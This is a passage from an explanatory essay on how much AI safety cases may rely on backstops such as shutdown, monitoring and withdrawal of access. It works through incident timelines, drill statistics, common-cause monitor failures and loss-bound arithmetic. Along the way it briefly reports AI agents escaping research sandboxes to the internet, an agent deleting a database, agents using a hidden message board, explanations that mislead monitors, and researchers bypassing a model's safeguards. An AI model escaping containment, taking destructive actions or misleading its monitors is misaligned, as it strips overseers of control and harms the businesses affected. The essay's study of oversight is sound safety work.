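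The rule applies to tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every other run of Astra with tools. It doesn't guarantee a stop within 30 minutes of the first harmful action. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces the activity, so a real problem could continue for an hour from that point, or longer if the alert waits for office hours. The rule also relies on people following it. If nine alerts in ten are false, staff may get into the habit of declaring the tenth false too.

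Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch'* describes a letter of 2 September in which OpenAI told members of Congress that it was developing monitors that could shut down activity without staff intervention in sufficiently serious cases. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where people would be too slow, such as when somebody is copying a model out of the company. They would also keep a manual trigger for failures that nobody anticipated when setting the thresholds.

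### What happens after somebody gives the order

In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works. Each job gets an identification number, which it sends with every request for output from a model. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Once somebody has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the job gets no more output. This can take up to 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking at every request. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests, so a crash can't leave the models running with no way to stop them.

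This is a sensible design because it doesn't rely on each researcher's code to stop itself, but it can only stop jobs that request permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that OpenAI continually checks whether anyone is running models outside the system. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company hasn't published independent tests or figures on how often it has used the switch.

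Thirty-five seconds is short compared with an hour of deliberation, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds. Harm may also continue after the model's output stops. As CIOL explains, the program around the model can keep running after Control Room has cut off the model, much as the shop's second process kept working through its queue. A test of the shutdown should therefore measure the time until the last harmful action, including any from queues, scheduled tasks and other copies of the credentials.

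The 35 seconds also apply only to research. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down the models it serves to customers, and Raj doesn't say how long those take. The best public evidence on how long it takes to withdraw a product comes from another company.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and its less restricted sister model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

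Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. A measure that should have been in the first row of the table therefore became one in the last row. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests that AI companies and their customers consider whether they need controls for establishing users' nationality.

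The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that called the model about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. This covers only one user and one route to the model, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the time was split between legal advice and technical work. The figure is still useful because few withdrawals have a public timestamp at each end. If the refund agent had run on Fable 5 and the shop had waited for Anthropic to stop it, the shop would have paid out another 185 false refunds in that time, or about $11,100. A business therefore needs its own switch for cutting off an agent's access to the model.

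Customers also reach models through other companies, and each of those routes has to close too. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests to various models, said it had suspended Fable 5 for all users and didn't know when the model would return, according to a notice quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The routes didn't all reopen together. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave 1 July as the date for Anthropic's own services, but promised only to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. A developer should therefore time withdrawal through each route separately and use the slowest time in its safety case.

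The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected that its older and weaker models could do the same, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government's reasoning isn't public. But if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, cutting off Fable 5 removed very little of the danger.

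The order lasted until 30 June, and users got the model back the next day, between 18 and 19 days after they had lost it. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company also agreed to security commitments. The model therefore returned with a restriction on its capabilities, which would have been far less disruptive than a shutdown if it had been ready on 12 June.

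### What breaks, and when anyone last tried it

Fable 5's users could easily switch to another model when it was suspended. When Willison lost access, the error message recommended an older model, Opus 4.8, and he was soon using it for his programming. But Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on it. Its suspension is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a hospital or a power company that lost a model it had used for a year.

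O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on a fallback with such customers in advance. It might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff, or the developer might keep the customer on an approved list. They also want contracts to give the developer the right to withdraw access, and to exempt withdrawals from any promise about service hours, so that the developer isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. An older model is a good fallback only if it doesn't have the same fault. In the invented incident with the hijacked requests, the company refuses to bring back earlier models until it has tested them. The shop's fallback could be a web form that collects refund requests for staff to handle in the morning.

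A written plan doesn't show how long it takes to withdraw access. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI listed escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. These are the right things to have, but a company that has them could still take ten minutes or ten hours to respond. The reviewer should ask for the date and log of the last rehearsal.

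A good rehearsal for the shop could start one night with a script that issues small false refunds to accounts the shop controls, without warning to the engineer. The shop records when the first refund went out, when the alarm sounded, when the engineer decided, when she gave the order and when the last refund left the queue. It also records when the web form was working and how long the agent took to come back, since an engineer who doubts that she can restart the agent will be slow to stop it. A rehearsal on another night tests what happens when the person with the authority to decide doesn't answer the phone. The shop should repeat the exercise whenever it changes staff, credentials or suppliers.

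The average of these times is the wrong figure for a worst-case bound. The slowest is better, but a later withdrawal could take longer. If *n* drills took place under the same conditions as the next one, the chance that the next will be slower than all of them is 1/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 is equally likely to be the slowest. After nine drills, for example, the chance is 1 in 10. A real emergency will probably be harder than a drill, which makes the true chance higher.

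### Where withdrawal can't work

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can run the model. When OpenAI delayed an open model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that the company could not take the weights back after releasing them, as Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* reports. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme because nobody could enforce most of the restrictions. The same applies to stolen weights, because the thief can keep running them after the developer stops serving its own copy.

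Other copies are lawful but still outside the developer's direct control. A partner may hold the weights and run the model on its own machines, in which case the developer can contact the partner and rely on their contract but cannot shut the model down itself. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a record of everyone who has access to the model, how they access it, and where each copy runs. They also describe a case in which one company's mistake forces another to withdraw its product, even though the second company has lost none of its own weights. Criminals use the first company's leaked model to defeat the filters on the second company's model.

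Withdrawing access also doesn't stop effects that are already under way. If a user has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen and passed it on, closing the account prevents only further requests from that account. An agent may have written a program that runs every night without any model, and withdrawing access to the model would leave that program running. The developer can't guarantee an upper limit on how long harms like these take to stop, so a safety case has to rely on something other than withdrawal to address them.

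### Pausing training is easier than withdrawing a product

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 after incidents with its agents. These pauses are good evidence that a developer will interrupt its own work, but withdrawing a product is a different kind of decision.

| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks (announced 18 August) |
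| Reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | OpenAI | 11 days, until 1 October |
| All access to Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | 18 to 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July |

When OpenAI announced the August pause, its largest planned training run and much other work with Astra were still on hold. *Pacing our model development* stresses that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI lost time and had to do engineering work because of the pause, but customers noticed nothing.

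During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. OpenAI itself supplied the evidence that it was safe to resume. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in an earlier review. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organisations had not verified this.

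OpenAI took eleven days to make repairs in one pause and two weeks in the other. Neither figure measures how quickly it could stop, so it would be a mistake to use either as a stopping time in a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the pauses together with the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision was also easier than a withdrawal, since nobody outside the company had come to rely on the model. In the third case customers did lose a product, but a government forced the decision on a company that disagreed with it. None of the three cases shows a developer choosing to withdraw something its customers depended on.

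In medicine, too, the decision to halt a treatment usually takes far longer once it is on sale than during a trial. O'Brien and colleagues mention that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly each paused a Covid-19 trial after a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible.

### How long people take to decide

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) looked at medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal in any country was six years. For a quarter of the medicines, it was 15 years or more, and the delays did not consistently get shorter over the decades. The study covers only withdrawn medicines, so it leaves out harmful ones that are still on sale.

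Withdrawing an AI model need not take six years, because some of its harms are easier to trace than a drug's side effects. A shop can trace a false refund to its agent in minutes, whereas a doctor who sees one patient with liver damage can't easily tell whether a pill caused it. Harms that only show up in statistics are more like side effects. An agent that politely refuses valid refunds, or an assistant that gives slightly worse advice to some patients, produces scattered complaints with many possible explanations. Developers who expect to withdraw a model quickly over such a harm should explain why they would be faster than the drug regulators.

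Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show another kind of delay, in which the people in charge knew about the fault. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. Within ten days the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on what to do if the fault recurred. According to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, FAA analysts estimated in December 2018 that, without a repair, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA did so on 13 March. The FAA did not clear the MAX to fly again until November 2020.

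An AI developer who leaves a faulty model in service while training a correction takes a similar gamble. The gamble may be reasonable. The MAX is famous because the interim measure failed, and interim measures that work get much less attention. Grounding a fleet is far more disruptive than returning customers to an earlier model, which should make an AI company quicker to act. But a bad update reaches every copy of a model at once, and agents can do a lot of damage in less than 132 days. I would be wary of any number taken from this case, but a developer can copy one precaution from it. A decision to keep running a model with a known fault should have a written expiry date, after which the model stops unless somebody renews the decision.

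### Who can order a withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that serves many different uses) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first demand documents, evaluate the model and open a dialogue with the provider. National authorities can separately order dangerous AI systems off the market, within 15 working days at most.

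The Commission's power to enforce these rules on general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal so far. An order would probably come too slowly to be a backstop for an incident that unfolds in hours, because the Commission can take so many other steps first. It would also apply only in the EU. Withdrawals of medicines have often had similar geographic limits. Of the 462 medicines in the study, 179 were withdrawn in a single country and only 43 worldwide.

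The US order against Fable 5 took effect immediately, under export controls that the government normally uses to keep technology from foreigners. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Establishing those facts takes time, however, and the model would have kept running in the meantime even if the government had been right that it was unsafe. The law could reduce this conflict by allowing a short emergency suspension on thin evidence, which would lapse unless the government then made its case.

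Two proposals set out what developers would have to do before such an order. The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of the US Congress put forward in July, would require developers of particularly powerful systems to keep the technical ability to suspend them after certain incidents, according to Digital Trends. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a safety case about national security before release. Any event that weakens a claim in the safety case would count as an incident, and developers would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If the safety case claimed that a shutdown would take one hour and a drill took four, the developer would have to report the drill as an incident, even if the delay had harmed no one.

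## Deciding how much a safety case may rely on each backstop

If a shutdown drill takes four hours instead of one, the safety case should rely less on the shutdown. How much less depends on the safeguards around it, because a backstop seldom works alone. The developer therefore has to determine how the backstops interact before assigning a number to any one of them.

### Chains and alternatives

Suppose the shop's monitoring notices 90% of bad nights. When the alarm sounds, the engineer stops the agent in time on 95% of occasions, and after a timely stop the repair succeeds on 80%. The shop escapes a loss only if all three steps work:

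0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.684

The chain works about 68% of the time, less often than its weakest link. Perfect monitoring would raise that to only 76%, and perfect repair to 85.5%.

The multiplication is exact if the shop measures each step only in cases where the previous one worked. If it measures the steps separately, the answer could be anywhere from 65% (if the failures never coincide) to 80% (if they coincide as often as possible), which is a tolerable uncertainty.

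In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training reached the internet. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as the company expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The incident supports relying on OpenAI's monitoring but weakens the case for relying on its shutdown process. OpenAI's Control Room has since reduced the time needed to carry out a shutdown, but it can't resolve disagreements about whether to shut a run down.

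Several monitors that watch the same event are alternatives, because one alert is enough. The failure rates multiply only in this arrangement. If three independent monitors each miss 1 incident in 10, then 1 incident in 1,000 gets past all three.

People often call both independent alternatives and successive stages "layers", which makes the two easy to confuse. OpenAI's monitoring has four layers, but NDTV Profit describes most of them as stages that each pass suspicious cases to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probes, the AI reviewer and the investigating agent each pass on 90% of the real incidents they receive. Together they would catch 73%, compared with 99.9% if they were independent alternatives. The random 5% of traffic that skips the probes' verdict would recover few of the missed incidents. The stages save money and cut false alarms, but adding another can't raise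 the share of incidents that reach a person.

### When safeguards fail together

Three monitors are unlikely to be fully independent. They might read the same log, or their designers might have overlooked the same kind of attack. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have used the beta-factor model to estimate the effect of such common-cause failures. Let *Q* be the share of incidents that each monitor misses, and let β (beta) be the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all the monitors. The chance that all three miss an incident is then approximately:

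β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)³

With *Q* and β both at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1 in 93. When a tenth of the misses are common to all three monitors, the chance that all three miss is more than ten times the figure we got by multiplying.

| Number of monitors, each missing 1 in 10 | All miss if independent | All miss if β is 1% | All miss if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
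| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 912 | 1 in 99 |

With β at 10%, adding monitors cannot bring the chance that they all fail together below 1 in 100. An operator with three monitors would gain almost nothing from a fourth, but could gain a lot by making the existing three more different from one another.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 gives engineers a way to estimate β, the fraction of failures that redundant components share, for sensors and valves. The estimate is usually no more than about 10%. There is no such guidance for AI monitors, and two monitors built on the same language model could easily share far more than 10% of their misses.

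Backstops built by different designers can still miss the same failures. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program and ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle.

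The same could happen to monitors that share no parts. Suppose each monitor misses 2% of ordinary incidents and 82% of difficult ones, and a tenth of incidents are difficult. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but all three miss the same difficult incident 55% of the time (0.82³). Over all incidents, they jointly miss 1 in 18, so the third monitor adds very little. The beta-factor model would give the right answer only if β were set above 50%.

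It's safer to measure joint failures directly, by running every monitor on the same staged incidents and counting the ones that all of them miss. By the rule of three, showing that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 varied incidents with no joint miss. Few operators could stage that many, and those who can't should not claim 1 in 1,000 by multiplying three separate results.

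### Looking for shared causes

Staged incidents reveal only the shared causes that the operator happened to stage. Hazard analysis searches for them more systematically. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three versions of it to AI coding agents inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from what real companies have published.

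One version, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, the analyst asks how it could lead to harm, then looks for the causes. Somebody might fail to take the action, take it when it does damage, take it at the wrong moment, or end it too soon. If the shop applied this to revoking the agent's credentials, it might find that the engineer could act too late because the refund totals reach her an hour late. If the agent's cap relies on the same totals, the slow data feed weakens both safeguards, even though every component works as designed.

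Changing to a new model can weaken several backstops at once, and many AI companies will face this problem. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) explains that a new model behaves differently from the old one from the first day, while the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old one. The results of earlier drills and the reviewers' sense of what normal work looks like go out of date on the same day.

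The agent's own explanations can also cause several backstops to fail together. When an agent submits code and explains what it did and why, the reviewer tends to accept the stated intent. An AI monitor can be misled by the same explanation, which is probably why METR found that an Anthropic monitor did far worse when it had access to the model's reasoning. A human reviewer and an AI monitor who both read the agent's explanation are therefore not independent. Over months, people also come to judge the agent's later work against its earlier code and tests, so if the agent consistently misses some kind of error, the tests meant to catch that error can miss it too.

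Carlucci and colleagues also warn about changes that each seem sensible on their own. For example, staff may remove monitoring rules that have never flagged a real problem. But a rule for a rare and severe event will usually have flagged nothing, so staff could remove the backstops they most need.

In the published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They found a named role that can expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but none that can reduce it. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but an outside reviewer shouldn't give credit for withdrawal of access until somebody can name the person who would order it.

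The analysis doesn't produce a probability, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw the system differently and find other hazards. They rejected methods that multiply the probabilities of each step in an accident because too little data exists on losing control of AI systems. Hazard analysis is therefore better at showing that two safeguards don't deserve separate credit than at showing that they do. The shop can do a basic version in an afternoon by listing every person, credential, log and supplier that each backstop needs, then circling the entries that appear under more than one backstop.

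### How other industries limit credit

Chemical plants also depend on safeguards that they rarely use. Many plants analyse these safeguards with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, described in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). The analyst picks one accident, estimates how often it would begin, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each qualifying safeguard fails. To qualify, a safeguard must be able to prevent the harm by itself, not depend on whatever started the accident or on another qualifying safeguard, and be auditable.

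Analysts usually assume that a person responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, and they assume even that much reliability only if the alarm is clear, the written procedure is simple and there is enough time to carry it out. Two alarms that wake the same engineer count as one backstop. A related standard, IEC 61511, lets analysts claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, unless its makers built it to the stricter rules for safety systems.

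For the refund agent, the accident is a loss of more than $3,000 in one night. The agent goes wrong once in 200 nights, or about 1.8 times a year. Suppose tests show that the cap fails no more than 1 time in 100. The shop would like to multiply that by a 1 in 10 failure rate for the engineer and claim one such loss in about 550 years.

But the safety case can't give the engineer any credit. At 40 refunds an hour, losses reach $3,000 after 75 minutes, and the alarm didn't sound until minute 90. Only the cap counts, so the claim falls to one loss in about 55 years. The engineer took another 60 minutes to decide and shut the agent off, so the alarm would have to sound within 15 minutes, or after 10 refunds, for her to earn any credit. An earlier alarm would have little downside for the shop apart from some false alarms.

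Some regulators also limit how much reliability operators can claim for combined safeguards. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises in its *Safety Assessment Principles* that operators should generally not claim a common-cause failure rate below one per 100,000 demands, however many identical channels a system has. The regulator calls this figure a judgement about what the available data can support.

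These limits can't simply carry over to AI. The 1 in 10 figure for human response comes from industries with trained operators and decades of accident records, and an engineer woken by an AI agent's alarm may well do worse. The shop should treat 1 in 10 as the most it could claim with good evidence. Until it has measured her response, it is safer to follow Srivastava's rule and give human oversight no credit. LOPA also assumes that accidents start at random, but an attacker can wait until the engineer is on holiday.

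### What testing can establish

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how reliable anyone can show software to be. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and nobody has other evidence about it, they put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours at:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. The chance reaches 99% only for the next 10 hours. These figures depend on a particular way of representing ignorance about the failure rate, but other reasonable ways also require very long records. For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion hours, and testing a single system for that long would take more than 100,000 years.

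Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as a careful development process, experience with similar systems or several separately written versions, and concluded that none of it could justify such extreme figures. Separately written versions help, but nobody can assume that they fail independently, and showing how independent their failures are requires roughly as much testing as before.

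Most backstops don't need such figures. The shop's cap is needed about twice a year, and a failure rate of 1 in 100 would be good enough for many shops. An automated test run overnight could support that rate. A developer whose safety case depends on a backstop failing less than once in a million times should redesign the deployment, because no realistic series of drills will support the claim.

Other evidence can still count. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) proposed a cautious way to include it, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, such as 90% confidence that the alarm's miss rate is at most 1%, and then assumes the worst about everything else.

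Before any drills, the worst case is that the alarm misses exactly 1% of incidents if the belief is right and every incident if it is wrong. The chance that it misses the next one is:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, or 10.9%

A single successful drill shows that the alarm doesn't miss every incident. After *n* successes, the worst remaining possibility is a miss rate *z* that is high enough to do damage but low enough to have survived *n* drills. The chance of missing the next incident is then:

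[0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1 × *z* × (1 − *z*)ⁿ] ÷ [0.9 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − *z*)ⁿ]

The assessor uses whichever *z* gives the highest answer. For 10 drills, *z* is about 10% and the answer is 1.4%.

| Confidence, before drills, that the miss rate is at most 1% | No drills | 10 without a miss | 50 without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Ten drills look far more useful here than under the rule of three, which could rule out only miss rates above 26%. The 1.4% figure is the chance of missing the next incident, while 26% is an upper limit on the miss rate, but most of the difference between them comes from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who chooses 90% because it gives a comfortable answer has assumed most of the conclusion, so that confidence needs support from something other than the drills, such as an inspection of the alarm's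 code or its record at other shops.

Like the rule of three, the table covers only the kinds of incident that the drills included.

### Doubt about the argument itself

The calculations so far assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues that when a calculated risk is very low, the chance of a mistake in the calculation often matters more than the result. One of its examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in it as inert.

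Suppose a developer argues that the chance of an unacceptable loss is 1 in 1,000, and a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is worthless. If a worthless argument meant that the loss was certain, the overall chance would be:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051, or about 1 in 20

That last assumption is pessimistic, because an agent can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. If the reviewer would put the risk at 1 in 10 without the argument, the overall chance is about 1 in 170, which is still nearly six times the developer's figure. The reviewer should ask both how likely the argument is to fail and what the risk would be if it did.

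Better safeguards barely change the harsher figure. If the developer improved them until the argument gave a chance of 1 in a million, the overall chance would fall only from 5.1% to 5.0%. The developer would do better to have somebody check the argument, or to find a second argument that doesn't share its assumptions. For example, the shop could keep its cap and also pay refunds from a separate account that holds only $5,000 and has no overdraft. If the reasoning about the cap were wrong, the balance would still limit the refunds. If each argument had an independent 5% chance of being worthless, both would be worthless 1 time in 400. But arguments can fail for the same reason, just as monitors can, and neither of these covers an agent that promises refunds by email and leaves the shop owing the money.

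### What developers have claimed

On 29 September 2026, nine days after the escape during training, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases, listed on its *Safety Systems* page as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the use of models inside the company and by customers. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

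Several of the proposals would justify relying more on backstops. OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, so that one compromised log can't mislead both the monitors and the investigators. It also recommends alerts that page the person on call and pause the run automatically. Either the person or the automatic pause could stop the run, so they are alternatives for the second link of the chain. They are worth counting separately only if they don't fail together, and in September the automatic stop failed in a way that also confused the people involved.

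In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) says the guidelines would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. They require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve a training run. He would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the veto doesn't rest with one level of management. The beta-factor model also supports his proposal, because three executives who read the same document under the same deadline may overlook the same flaw.

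Zvi also worries about a safety case that works by listing risks, and doubts that the complete set of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Ord and colleagues formalised this doubt, and listing more risks can't remove it. But the same objection applies to any safety case, so it is a reason to limit what a safety case claims, and Zvi still wants OpenAI to go ahead.

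Raj reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Approval is therefore a safeguard too, but its value depends on how carefully approvers scrutinize each case, and it deserves little credit if they accept nearly all of them.

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI describes four layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model is in wider use. This is sensible, but it means that evidence from one stage doesn't carry over to the next. For example, a safety case can't rely on the sandbox having held throughout training once staff have connected the model to the internet.

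OpenAI says it checks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. The Hugging Face incident shows why it has to test them together. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards in the same evaluations that its monitors didn't cover. Assessing each safeguard where it was normally in use would have missed this overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore how to estimate the remaining risk from tests of individual safeguards.

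Anthropic makes its argument in Risk Reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the reports should set out the threats, evidence and safeguards, and analyze the overall risk. A forerunner, Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), put the risk of its model's sabotage contributing to a catastrophe at "very low, but not completely negligible". Stating the risk in words avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from it how much the risk would rise if one of the safeguards didn't work.

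As of June 2026, Anthropic reviewed its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week, according to Help Net Security. A warning could arrive after the agent's code had already become part of the company's software. A safety case could therefore give this kind of monitoring some credit against sabotage that takes weeks, but none against an action that does its damage within one session. A reviewer could check whether a Risk Report's conclusion still holds when monitoring gets no credit against fast harms. If it doesn't, the report relies on monitoring to stop harms that happen before anyone reviews the session.

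### Criticism of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They argue that the usual justification for AI safety cases, that aviation and nuclear power use them, fails unless developers also adopt those industries' methods. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and the tests before release are only one step. In many AI safety cases, by contrast, the main reason to believe that a model is safe is that its developer looked for problems at the end of development and found none.

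In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on test results, with no argument for why those results are enough. Another paper implies that evidence about an organisation's safety culture matters only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, and the incidents of 2026 support their view. In June, OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board and let the run continue, a decision that a better monitor would not have prevented.

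Advocates had already conceded part of this. The UK AI Security Institute warned readers not to expect high confidence from its 2024 safety case sketches, which were meant to map uncertainties and open problems. It was also unsure how much formal structure suits AI, because the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments. Buhl and colleagues also describe the methods as being at an early stage. Mapping uncertainties is a fair aim for a research programme, but it doesn't help a company that wants to rely on a safety case this year.

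Other critics object to safety cases altogether. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks they make people reason worse, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* raises a similar concern that asking someone to argue for safety encourages motivated reasoning. Joshua Clymer, who helped to introduce safety cases for AI, replies there that they are valuable mainly because they make researchers think more clearly. He says they led him to consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use.

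Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case does involve collecting evidence about risk, from the start of development onwards. They also point out, in reply to Bowen and colleagues, that military engineers keep reassessing a system until they retire it. Bowen and colleagues had read British military standards as letting testing stop once a developer has one compelling safety case.

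These answers describe good practice, but they don't remove the incentive to give backstops too much credit. The company that writes the safety case usually wants to release the model, and it chooses how much credit each backstop gets. One proposed remedy is a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that the British Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected this idea, and that its inventors had meant it to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. OpenAI's guidelines include a milder version, a "pre-mortem" in which people record their dissent in advance. The most useful dissent would be about particular numbers. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the release could go through the safety case, remove any credit that isn't supported by a measurement or that depends on a safeguard already counted, and recalculate the risk.

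## Calculating a loss bound

After removing the unsupported credit from a safety case, an assessor can use the remaining figures to calculate the loss that an episode of misbehaviour would cause.

Suppose an agent that goes wrong does *d* dollars of damage an hour. If monitoring catches it and the time to stop is *t* hours, the gross damage is *d* × *t*. Monitoring misses a share *m* of episodes, and those continue for *a* hours, until an independent audit finds them. An average episode therefore lasts (1 − *m*) × *t* + *m* × *a* hours. The operator later recovers a share *r* of the damage, so a share 1 − *r* remains. Some losses, such as a leak in the first few seconds, are irreversible at once, and no backstop reduces them. Call these *s*. The expected loss per episode is then:

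*s* + (1 − *r*) × *d* × [(1 − *m*) × *t* + *m* × *a*]

Suppose a large retailer now runs the refund agent. When the agent goes wrong, it issues about 333 false refunds an hour at $60 each, so *d* is $20,000. Monitoring catches 90% of episodes, and staff stop those within an hour. A monthly comparison with the warehouse's records finds the other 10% after 720 hours. The retailer recovers 80% of the money and, for now, suffers no immediate irreversible loss.

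0.2 × $20,000 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 720) = $291,600

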